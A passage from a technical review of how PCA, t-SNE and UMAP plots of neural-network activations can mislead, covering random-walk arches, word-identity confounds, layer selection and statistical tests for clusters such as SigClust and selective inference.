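Token sequences are slightly different because a later token's activation isn't the sum of earlier ones, but nearby positions often share context and so have similar activations. Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that this kind of smoothness, over time or space, is enough to make PCA return oscillating components. As Dyer and Kording summarise the result, the same happens with brief signals that are copies of each other with different delays. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* includes a small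 simulation of such delayed copies. The firing of six neurons rises and falls identically, but at random delays, and the first two components trace a horseshoe.

Smoothness may therefore partly explain the wavy pattern of token positions that Ning and colleagues saw in GPT-2. GPT-2's learned position vectors are known to form a spiral, which probably also contributes to the pattern.

Neuroscientists have argued over related plots for years. Lebedev and colleagues, in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalyzed recordings in which the population's activity appeared to rotate during a movement. They shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, which destroys any condition-specific coordination between neurons. The rotation remained, so it could not be evidence of that coordination. In economics, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020),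 in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, study a similar problem, in which the eigenvalues of many slowly changing series can make the series look related when they aren't.

A control for ordered data has to keep the order. A commenter on Vaintrob's post suggests shuffling the data to break its correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. A random walk would pass that test easily, because its large first eigenvalue comes from the smoothness that shuffling removes. A fairer test compares the data with artificial walks made from its own steps. Each walk is made by taking the differences between consecutive checkpoints or layers, flipping the sign of each difference at random, and adding them up again. If PCA on a few hundred of these walks gives arches like the real one, the real arch is not evidence of anything.

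Training runs may differ from a pure random walk in ways that aren't obvious from the plot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of two image classifiers during training, a linear model and the much larger ResNet-50. The variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift, where every step includes a constant push in one direction. In a long walk with drift, the first component is the drift and the others behave as they do in a pure random walk. The drift is real, but the loops in the remaining components need no explanation beyond the random walk.

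### When a turning point is real

A curve that looks like a parabola may still be meaningful. One commenter replied to Vaintrob that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to measure development rather than elapsed time, and the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of that development, which could be far from the midpoint of training. The commenter had only partly proved this claim and advised treating it with caution.

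In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small transformers to predict numbers from examples in the input. Each network saw a different number of underlying tasks, from one to unlimited. A network can solve this problem with ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, or it can memorise the tasks in its training data. They ran PCA on the outputs of all the networks at 2,203 checkpoints each. The networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks followed a curved path that bent towards ridge regression, then turned towards memorisation.

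They warn that such a turn could be a Lissajous effect, and say they treat it as meaningful only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks, which doesn't depend on the PCA. For the network trained on 128 tasks, that loss was lowest around step 14,700 of 150,000 and then rose, as one would expect if the network first learned a general method and then lost it. They also calculated what an ideal ridge regression would output and placed it in the plot without using it to choose the axes. Finally, they measured each network's distance to the two ideal solutions without any projection.

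The two plotted components explain only 27.5% of the variance, far below the 76% for a single random walk, because the data contain many different paths. There is good evidence for a real turn, but most of it comes from the loss and the distances. The plot alone is less reliable because its shape depends on which checkpoints are included. When Carroll and colleagues used only evenly spaced checkpoints, the curves looked quite different from those with logarithmic spacing, which takes many more checkpoints from early training. PCA gives each checkpoint equal weight, so saving more checkpoints from one period gives that period more influence over the axes.

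### Word identity

A plot can also show real groups that reflect something other than their labels. For instance, true and false answers may end in different words, and that difference alone can separate their average activations.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) ran truthful and hallucinated answers through three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token of each answer. A plot in the main text shows Llama's layer 14 activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The truthful and hallucinated answers form distinct patches in the plot. A probe at about that depth ranked a random truthful answer above a random hallucinated one 91% of the time.

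In an appendix, Aiersilan chooses layers differently, looking for the one with the highest separation ratio in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This ratio is the distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes. In six of the 12, the highest ratio was at block 0, where the plots show heavily overlapping clouds. Aiersilan attributes the high ratio there to word identity rather than truthfulness. The set-up strongly supports this, because block 0 is the model's input embedding, where the last token's vector contains no information from the rest of the answer. That vector can differ between true and false answers only if they tend to end in different tokens.

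A probe at layer 14 can still use the same differences in wording, along with whatever the model has computed about truth. A word-count classifier would show how much of the probe's accuracy these differences could explain. A researcher can also build the dataset so that each final word appears equally often in true and false answers.

### Choosing the best-looking layer or panel

Plotting the layer where a probe works best is a reasonable way to illustrate a signal that the probe has already established, but it is weaker as independent evidence for that signal. Llama has 33 candidate layers, counting block 0, and Aiersilan's probes had about 80 held-out answers per dataset. If no layer contained any information and the layers' scores were independent, the best of the 33 would still score about 63%, where chance is 50%. Selection therefore cannot explain a score of 91%, but it could explain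 small differences between neighbouring layers. Selection can mislead more in a plot, because the reader has no score to correct and can't see the discarded panels.

Plotting every pair of the first ten principal components gives 45 plots per layer, or 1,440 plots across 32 layers. If a striking pattern turns up by chance in one plot out of 500, a researcher who looks at all 1,440 should expect to find about three.

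The search for circular representations in language models is a rare case where researchers have said publicly roughly how many plots they examined. They grouped related features from sparse autoencoders, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results along the top principal components. The days of the week formed a circle, and so did the months. In a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, one of the researchers writes that they looked at thousands of panels, most of which were not obviously interesting. Of about 2,000 groups from Mistral-7B, only the days and the months were clearly interesting.

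The circles remain credible despite being found among 2,000 panels, because the calendar fixes the order in advance. Seven points on a circle can be arranged in 360 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so the days of the week have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in the right order at random. A chance match would be likely if all 2,000 panels showed features with a natural circular order, but few groups of features have one. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. A vague shape such as "two clumps and a tail" is weaker evidence, since nobody specified it before looking.

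It helps if the researcher chooses the layer and components using half of the inputs and plots the other half, as with label axes. It also helps to state how many panels they examined.

A plot that shows no groups needs the same caution. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model's correct and incorrect answers easier to distinguish using its activations. Their PCA plots showed no clearer separation after fine-tuning. They don't treat this as evidence on its own, because the top two components capture only a small part of the variance. Instead, they rely on probes trained on the full vectors, which have 3,072 coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B. For that model, the probes' ranking score rose from 0.81 to 0.85–0.86 on one set of trivia questions but fell from 0.75 to 0.71–0.74 on another question set.

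## What t-SNE and UMAP plots can and cannot show

An empty strip between two groups in a PCA plot reflects a real gap, but an empty strip in a t-SNE or UMAP plot may not. Both methods move every point separately to keep its near neighbours close, and the width of the space between groups depends on the method as well as the data.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, first turns distances in the full space into neighbour probabilities. If D_ij is the squared distance between inputs i and j, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

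P(j|i) = exp(−D_ij / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−D_ik / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over all inputs k other than i, and the width σ_i sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose there are three other inputs, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from i, and 2σ_i² is 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

The user sets the widths indirectly, through a parameter called the perplexity. t-SNE adjusts each width σ_i until the exponential of the entropy of i's neighbour probabilities equals the perplexity. This is the formula for the effective rank, with neighbour probabilities in place of variance shares, so the perplexity is an effective number of neighbours (2.04 in the example). Inputs in sparse regions get larger widths than inputs in dense regions, so the size of an island in the plot does not reliably show how spread out the group is.

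Next, t-SNE adds P(j|i) and P(i|j) and divides by 2n, which gives one number P_ij per pair and a total of 1. For each pair in the plot, it computes a matching number Q_ij proportional to 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance between the two points. This function has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. It falls to 1% of its maximum at a distance of 9.9, compared with 2.1 for exp(−r²). The heavy tail makes room for moderately distant points on a crowded plane, but it also stretches modest differences into wide gaps.

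Finally, t-SNE moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the loss

Σ P_ij ln(P_ij / Q_ij)

Placing true neighbours far apart adds a lot to the loss, because P_ij is large and Q_ij is small, but placing two unrelated points side by side adds little directly, because P_ij is close to zero. The loss has many local minima, so different starting layouts can produce different plots.

### How UMAP differs

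UMAP starts from a graph that connects each input to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The weight of a connection is exp(−(d − d₁)/σ_i), where d is the ordinary distance and d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP sets σ_i so that each input's weights add up to log₂k. It combines the weights a and b from the two directions into a + b − ab. It then compares this combined weight with a heavy-tailed similarity on the plane, much like the one t-SNE uses.

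UMAP is then meant to minimise a cross-entropy loss in which connected points attract each other and all other pairs repel. Computing every repulsion would take too long, so each time UMAP pulls a connected pair together, it pushes one of the two away from a few randomly chosen points. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, derived the loss that this shortcut minimises on average. With 10,000 inputs, 15 neighbours and five random points per pull, their formula gives the repulsion between two unconnected points a weight of about 0.002, instead of the intended 1.

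The weakened repulsion makes UMAP's groups tight and thin. Damrich and Hamprecht gave UMAP 1,000 points from a ring that was already two-dimensional, and used their original positions as the starting layout. UMAP still squeezed the ring's width almost to a line. They also found that the exact connection weights hardly matter. When they inverted the non-zero weights on data from worm cells, they got a similar picture, because UMAP mostly shows which points are neighbours.

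How crisp the groups look in a UMAP plot depends partly on the algorithm's settings. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) reports running UMAP on the same images of handwritten digits with and without its usual gradual reduction of the step size. Neighbours ended up 0.56 units apart on average with the reduction and 1.71 without it. Without the reduction, a full-sized attractive step between two neighbours that are already very close overshoots and leaves them further apart than before, so the edges of the groups stay fuzzy.

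### Why distances become nearly equal when the PR is high

t-SNE and UMAP both rely on some inputs being nearer than others, and these differences shrink relative to the average distance as the PR rises. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared distances between inputs, divided by their mean, is √(2/PR), the same formula used earlier for linear plots.

Take two independent inputs. Along the k-th principal component, the difference between them is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2λ_k. Its square has a mean of 2λ_k and a variance of 8λ_k². The components of a Gaussian are independent, so the squared distance has a mean of 2Σλ_k and a variance of 8Σλ_k². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

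√(8Σλ_k²) / (2Σλ_k) = √(2/PR)

Squared distances vary by 20% of their mean when the PR is 50, and by 1% when it is 20,000. The PR of Llama-3.1-8B's activations can be at most 4,096, at which the variation would be 2.2%.

Multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to preserve all distances, does badly when the distances are nearly equal. As de Bodt and colleagues point out, no flat picture can reproduce thousands of such distances, and the result is usually a featureless disc. t-SNE avoids this problem by adapting the width σ_i of the Gaussian around each input. If an input's squared distances to all the others lie within a few per cent of each other, t-SNE shrinks σ_i until those small differences produce the required perplexity. The plot therefore doesn't show how small the differences were.

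### The same plot from very different data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turned this observation into a set of theorems. The key fact, which Lee and Verleysen had described in 2011, is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged. This multiplies each exponential by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels in the division. In the example above, adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances from 1, 1.41 and 2 to 10.05, 10.10 and 10.20, but the probabilities remain 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

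Data with the enlarged distances always exist. One way to build them is to give each input its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that input and zero for all others. Any two inputs then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

By adding a large constant and shrinking the whole dataset back to its former size, one can make all the distances as nearly equal as one likes. Bergam and colleagues conclude that every picture t-SNE can settle on, including one with perfectly separated islands, can also come from almost equidistant points. They applied the construction to measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The altered data gave practically the same t-SNE plot as the original, but had a far lower silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. (A low silhouette score need not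 mean that there are no clusters, for reasons the next section explains.)

Nearly identical datasets can also give completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and t-SNE produced very different arrangements depending on the changes. The researchers chose these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary t-SNE plots are arbitrary. In real data with a high PR, small differences in distance may well carry information, but a reader can't tell from the plot whether the differences were large or tiny.

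Unlike t-SNE, UMAP is not exactly invariant to adding a constant to all squared distances, but its plot of the altered blood-cell data also looked much like the original. This is probably because adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. Only the connection weights change, and they have little effect on the plot.

### What this means for dimensionality

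The added constant also changes the PR. For n inputs, it raises each of the n − 1 possible covariance eigenvalues by the same amount, c = C/(2n). The PR becomes

(Σλ_k + (n − 1)c)² / Σ(λ_k + c)²

and approaches n − 1 as c grows, because the original differences between eigenvalues become negligible. The table starts from 1,000 inputs whose variance is split equally among five components. All four rows have exactly the same t-SNE plots.

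| Constant added, as a multiple of the mean squared distance | PR | Effective rank | Variance in first two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 20 | 139 | 20% |
| 10 | 378 | 822 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 980 | 993 | 0.6% |

A t-SNE plot therefore does not reliably indicate the PR or the effective rank, and a few distinct clusters are not evidence that the activations are low-dimensional. Correcting the PR for sample size makes the rows differ even more. The constant increases only the comparisons of an input with itself, and the correction leaves these out of the denominator. The corrected PR of the last row is therefore about 51,000.

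The exact construction can need up to n − 1 dimensions for n points, so it doesn't fit 50,000 activations into Llama's 4,096 coordinates. But an approximate version arises naturally, because independent noise of equal variance in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The t-SNE plots looked much the same throughout, although the distances became steadily more uniform as the number of dimensions rose.

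The best argument for the invariance is that ignoring the extra dimensions is useful if they contain only noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. The invariance hides the PR, but it also lets t-SNE find groups in data where a histogram of distances shows none.

### One extra point, and many outliers

A t-SNE plot can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot barely changed.

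Near-equal distances explain the effect. If the variance is 1 in every dimension and the groups are not very far apart, the squared distance is typically about 4,000 between two original points but only about 2,000 between an original point and the average. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. At a perplexity of 30, a common setting, t-SNE would assign more than half of each original point's neighbour probability to the added point and spread the rest fairly evenly over the other 399, leaving little to distinguish one group from the other. In data with a low PR, many points have real neighbours closer than the average, so the added point does less harm.

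The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, where each input gives all its probability to its nearest neighbour, but the experiments show similar damage at ordinary settings and with up to 5,000 points. A single added point changed UMAP plots less. A researcher who wants to mark the mean activation on a t-SNE plot could easily include it in the data as one more row, and these results are a reason to leave such averages out.

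t-SNE can hide outliers. It gives every input a total neighbour probability of at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of inputs, so even an extremely remote point has to sit fairly close to some others in the plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. The very large activations at the first token in language models could blend into a t-SNE plot in the same way, so a PCA plot is worth checking first.

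### How many dimensions neighbourhoods need

In a companion paper, *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study how many dimensions a plot needs to preserve neighbourhoods. People often defend t-SNE and UMAP by saying that they do this, even if they distort distances. The paper treats the data as a graph in which lines connect neighbours, and requires the plot to place all neighbours within some radius of each other and all other pairs further apart. For an overwhelming majority of graphs with n points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to log n, even if the plot can use any kind of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, it grows in proportion to n.

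Suppose one point is a neighbour of all the others, but none of the others are neighbours of each other. A plot that preserves these relationships must place the others near the first point while keeping them apart from one another, and a plane has room to do this for only a few points.

None of this proves that a particular plot is wrong, because "most graphs" means most of all possible graphs, and neighbour graphs of activations are not random draws from that collection. Even a line can preserve the neighbourhoods if the data fall into groups in which all points are neighbours of each other and have no neighbours outside the group. Rings and chains also need few dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs with built-in clusters as well. These typically still need a dimension that grows with log n, but the proven requirement becomes weaker as the clusters become more pronounced,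 provided the picture may let neighbours and non-neighbours overlap somewhat.

The explicit bound is also weak at ordinary sample sizes. If the plot can use any kind of distance, most graphs of n inputs need a dimension of at least (log₂n − 2)/6, on a scale where the plane counts as 3. This is 1.9 for 10,000 inputs, and it rules out the plane only above about a million inputs. For graphs in which every point has 16 neighbours, which are closer to what UMAP uses, the bound rules out the plane only above about 20 million.

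The theorems apply to plots that represent every pair of points correctly, but a plot that preserves 80% of the neighbours can still be useful, and a researcher can measure that percentage. De Bodt and colleagues calculate the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that remain among its ten nearest in the two-dimensional plot. Across their four example datasets, t-SNE scored highest on this measure, while PCA and multidimensional scaling were best at preserving distances overall.

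### Two tests on neural networks

Researchers often use these plots to judge what a network has learned. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that do so, usually on the assumption that a better network gives better-separated groups. Draganov and Dohn tested this assumption informally on their colleagues. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and plotted its last convolutional layer at four points during training. The network was more than 90% accurate at three of these points and 72% accurate at the other. When shown both the t-SNE and UMAP plots, colleagues picked out the least accurate network about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time expected from guessing.

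The plots therefore gave some information, but much less than the accuracy figure did. However, accuracy also depends on the layers after the plotted one. The 72% network might have separated the digits well at that layer and made its mistakes later, in which case the plots were not misleading. A probe on the plotted layer would show whether this happened. Either way, a tidy plot was not a reliable sign of an accurate network.

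Draganov and Dohn also show that UMAP can respond to the wrong changes in simple three-dimensional data. Its plot of a flat sheet stayed much the same when they added a line of points sticking out of the sheet, but its plot of a rolled-up sheet changed considerably when they added 10 or 20 points exactly on the surface. PCA picked up the added line and was unaffected by the extra points on the rolled-up sheet.

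Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied a network that recovers transmitted bits from noisy radio signals. They summarised its activations for 40,000 inputs, applied UMAP, and looked for groups in the output with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves stray points unassigned.

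| Layer | Clusters without UMAP | Clusters after UMAP to five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 8 | 1,014 |
| Output | 139 | 1,176 |

In the intermediate layer without UMAP, one of the eight clusters held 33,063 activations and the other seven held 5 to 14 each, so there was essentially one group. After UMAP, the number of clusters varied erratically with HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. Raising this minimum from 5 to 9 reduced the number from 1,014 to 2, and raising the minimum to 11 brought the number back up to 236. In the output layer, the 1,176 clusters had no clear physical meaning, while some of the 139 clusters corresponded to very strong or very weak signals.

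Tuononen and colleagues conclude that the activations form a continuous surface, ordered mainly by the ratio of signal to noise. This fits what engineers know about receivers, which adapt gradually as noise increases. They suspect that UMAP split this surface into pieces. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because HDBSCAN also works poorly in many dimensions. It assigned no points to clusters when run on the raw, unsummarised activations.

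The continuous surface was easy to see in two-dimensional UMAP plots coloured by signal-to-noise ratio. The plots were a good source for the idea that noise orders the activations. The mistake was treating UMAP's output as data to cluster.

UMAP and t-SNE plots can also show continuous data as separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue aged 0 to 120 days. Methods designed for gradual change showed a developmental path, but UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and lost the path. In UMAP and t-SNE plots of human genomes, a person with parents from two continents may appear inside one group instead of between the two.

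### The case for using them anyway

The impossibility results limit what we can infer about the data from a plot, but there are guarantees about how some data will appear in one. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that if the data consist of sufficiently round and well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them as separate islands, and Arora, Hu and Kothari extended the guarantee to more general conditions. A t-SNE plot without islands is therefore some evidence against clusters of that kind, but little evidence against weaker ones. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions of the proofs.

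de Bodt and colleagues defend the plots on different grounds. They compare them to microscopes and see them as a way to find things nobody thought to look for. In their own work, such plots revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and wrong labels. A misleading island costs little if it only prompts a further test. They also argue that a published plot lets readers examine data they would never download. Their condition is that nobody should base a definitive scientific statement on the plot alone.

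This position is reasonable and suits interpretability research well. A researcher with 20,000 activations and no hypothesis can learn a lot in a few minutes by colouring a UMAP plot by topic, text length or final token. The colours might show, for example, that one cluster consists entirely of answers that end in "no".

Much of the advice in the review is about settings:

- **Perplexity or number of neighbours.** Try several values, because each brings out structure at a different scale. A group of 20 inputs can offer each member at most 19 neighbours, so at a perplexity of 50 its members have to attach themselves to outsiders. Leave purely technical settings, such as those of the optimiser, at their defaults.
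- **Starting layout.** Use an informative one, such as the leading principal components, instead of random positions. Even then, the distances between islands and their placement relative to each other may mean nothing.
- **Components kept beforehand.** Many analysts reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE or UMAP, which can change the result considerably. Take the two groups from the previous section, six standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions. Among the nearest 5% of inputs to a given one, only about 70% belong to its own group. Keeping 50 components that include the separating axis raises this to more than 90%. If PCA drops that axis, no later setting can recover the groups.
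- **Reporting.** Give the software version, the settings and the range of values tried, along with the share of neighbours preserved. Leave out axis ticks, which suggest that distances on the page are measurable.

de Bodt and colleagues advise against running clustering algorithms on two-dimensional plots, since the algorithm will pick up the distortions along with the data. They are more open to clustering in five to ten UMAP dimensions, which has given promising results in some fields, but they want more validation first. The radio receiver is a good reason for caution. Islands that survive changes of perplexity, starting layout and method are worth testing, and the place to test them is the full space.

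## Testing for clusters in the full space

A projection is a good way to notice a possible grouping, but confirming it requires a separate test. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that researchers often treated the projection that suggested a grouping as confirmation of it, and that misreadings of the plots were also common. The easiest test to start with is to run the same plotting method on artificial data that have no clusters.

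### The matched-covariance null

A matched-covariance null is a dataset drawn from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations. It has the same spectrum, so its participation ratio (PR), effective rank and variance shares are also the same. If the real plot shows groups and the null plots don't, the spectrum cannot be the reason for the groups.

Simply drawing new points from a Gaussian with the measured covariance doesn't quite work, because it adds sampling error a second time. With 200 inputs and a measured PR of 67, the new points would have a PR of about 50. The following procedure keeps the covariance exactly the same:

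1. Remove any outlier coordinate, centre the activations and run PCA, keeping every component with non-zero variance.
2. For each component, draw one normally distributed random number per input. Centre each column of random numbers, make the columns uncorrelated (a QR decomposition does this) and scale each one to the variance of the component it replaces.
3. Convert the new positions back into activation vectors and run the whole pipeline on them, including any clipping or rescaling, with the same settings. If the original plot was the best of 32 layers, make a null for every layer and keep the best of those.
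4. Repeat this 199 times. Score every plot with a number chosen in advance, such as the depth of the gap between the two largest groups. If b of the nulls score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (b + 1)/200.

If the inputs were independent draws from one Gaussian, the real data would be just as likely as any of the null datasets to have the highest score. The p-value is therefore exact, even when there are more coordinates than inputs. Statisticians call this procedure a rotation test.

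Researchers can also run the test by eye, by hiding the real plot among 19 null plots and asking a colleague who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. The colleague has a 5% chance of picking the real plot by luck.

A difference from the null shows only that the activations are not independent draws from a single Gaussian. Clusters could cause it, but so could a few very long activation vectors, a skewed distribution, or a smooth curve like the one that represents character counts in Claude. Several tokens from the same text can also form a clump because they share a context, so it is safer to use one activation per text. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes comparing the data with a single-peaked distribution that need not be Gaussian, which rules out some of these alternatives.

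### Four common measures

| Measure | What it computes | Null hypothesis | Problem when coordinates outnumber inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | How much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group | None | Noise pushes the score towards zero |
| Gap statistic | How much more tightly the data group than reference data do | Points spread evenly in a box | Noise dominates the distances, and the box is a poor match |
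| Hartigan's dip test | How far the values on one axis are from having a single peak | One peak | Some axis will show almost any split |
| SigClust | How much variance remains within groups after the best split in two | One Gaussian | Small samples distort the eigenvalues it needs |

The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, is probably the most familiar measure of clustering. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it lies between −1 and 1. Researchers usually report the average score over all points.

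For the earlier two groups six standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions, typical distances are √2,000, or 44.7, within a group and √2,036, or 45.1, between groups. The silhouette score is about

1 − √(2,000/2,036) = 0.009

These groups barely overlap, and they score about 0.80 along the axis that separates them. In the full space, they score below 0.25, which a common rule of thumb treats as no substantial structure. The other 999 dimensions lower the score because they contain only noise, which adds nearly the same amount to a and b and so pushes their ratio towards 1.

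For two equal groups δ standard deviations apart in d dimensions, the silhouette score is roughly (δ²/4)/d when d is large, which is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance within them. In high dimensions, the score therefore measures little more than how much of the variance the grouping accounts for. Like the PR, it can miss distinct groups if their separation accounts for only a small share of the variance.

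The silhouette score can also be high where there are no clusters. Points spread evenly along a line and split at the midpoint score 0.63, about 70 times the score of the two real groups. The silhouette is therefore a poor test of whether clusters exist, although it is reasonable to compare it with its value on matched-covariance null data split by the same method.

*An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (Sträng and Dinh, 2025) shows how to calculate a ceiling on the average silhouette score from the distances alone. For 1,000 inputs from the two-group example, the ceiling is about 0.06, so no grouping could score well. Computing the ceiling is a quick way to check whether a low score is informative. For example, the low score of the blood-cell data that Bergam and colleagues altered doesn't show that the groups in its t-SNE plot were imaginary.

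Other indices have similar problems. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) found that adding informative dimensions improved their performance at first and then reduced it, probably because the distances became too similar. The best index also depended on the clustering algorithm. The silhouette ranked first for three of the eight algorithms but seventh for another. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) notes that unequal group sizes can also distort the average silhouette.

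The gap statistic, published by Robert Tibshirani and colleagues in 2001, is meant to choose the number of groups k. For each k, the gap is the average log within-group sum of squares for points drawn uniformly from a box around the data, minus the same quantity for the data. The analyst picks the smallest k for which adding another group doesn't raise the gap by more than its sampling error. In the two-group example, the correct split lowers the logarithm by only 0.009. The reference points also spread out more than the data. In a box as wide as a sample of 1,000 Gaussian points, they have about three times the sample's variance in each direction. Replacing the box with matched-covariance nulls fixes this mismatch, but the difference to be detected is still small.

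Hartigan's dip test checks directly for a valley in the density of points along one axis. The dip is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the points and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The test suits the density definition of a cluster, but it requires an axis, and choosing the axis from the same data invalidates the result. With 500 inputs and 1,000 coordinates, practically any division of the inputs into two halves has an axis on which one half lands exactly at −1 and the other exactly at 1.

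### SigClust and its eigenvalues

SigClust, which Yufeng Liu and colleagues published in 2008, splits the data in two with k-means and divides the sum of squares within the groups by the total. This ratio, the cluster index, is the only score SigClust uses, and a low value means a strong split. The program then simulates many datasets from a single Gaussian whose covariance matches the data's, splits each in the same way and checks whether the real index is unusually low by comparison.

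*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) derives the index expected when there are no clusters. For a large Gaussian sample it is 1 − (2/π)p₁, where p₁ is the first principal component's share of the variance. Splitting a Gaussian in half accounts for 64% of the variance along its longest axis. Splitting the two groups that are six standard deviations apart accounts for 90% (9 out of 10), and SigClust detects this difference.

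The formula also explains why, as they mention, SigClust rejects the hypothesis of a single Gaussian for points spread evenly over a disc. The disc has no clusters, but cutting it in half accounts for 72% of the variance along the axis perpendicular to the cut, which is more than halving a Gaussian would.

With few inputs, the hard part is estimating the eigenvalues for the simulation. Huang and colleagues drew 100 points at a time from a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in the others. About five runs in 100 should give a p-value below 0.05, but none did with the sample eigenvalues and all 100 did with the original SigClust estimate.

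The original estimate raises every eigenvalue below the noise level to that level. With 100 points, 901 of the sample eigenvalues are zero, and raising them to 1 nearly doubles the total variance. The first component's share then appears to be 5.5% instead of 9.1%, so ordinary data appear too strongly split. Huang and colleagues recommend combining two estimates by using whichever gives the lower index in each simulation. Across 31 settings without clusters, this never gave more than five false positives in 100 at the 5% level. It usually gave far fewer, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against clusters.

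SigClust can also miss obvious groups, however many inputs there are. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, prove that this happens when another direction has much more variance than the one separating the groups. K-means then splits the data along that other direction, where they look Gaussian. For two groups six units apart, this starts when the other direction has a variance of about 14, compared with 10 for the separating direction, though the theorem guarantees failure only above 83. In language models, one outlier coordinate can hold most of the variance, so it makes sense to remove that coordinate before running SigClust.

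Small clusters are even harder to confirm. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows a case where SigClust could not validate a split between outliers and the rest of the data. A group with 1% of the inputs has to be 30 standard deviations from the rest to add as much variance as two equal groups that are six standard deviations apart.

### Why clusters always look significantly different

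A clustering algorithm divides data into groups that differ, so a test for differences between those groups will nearly always find them, even when the data has no real clusters. For example, if an analyst draws 100 points from a single bell curve and splits them at the middle, the averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is 13 standard errors in an ordinary t-test.

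In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered 600 immune cells into three groups by gene activity. A standard test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of groups, even though the cells were all of a single type.

Their own test measures how surprising the difference between two clusters' averages is, given that the algorithm produced those clusters. In effect, it slides the two clusters together and apart along the line joining their averages, records the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters, and compares the observed distance only with those. The p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 on the single cell type, and all were below 10⁻²⁷ on a mixture of three cell types. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means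 of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends it to single coordinates.

The test assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance, which the analyst has to estimate. It can also miss real differences when the observed distance is near the edge of the allowed range. In measurements of penguins, it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that came from different species and looked clearly separate. A small p-value shows only that two clusters have different averages, as the two ends of a continuous curve also would.

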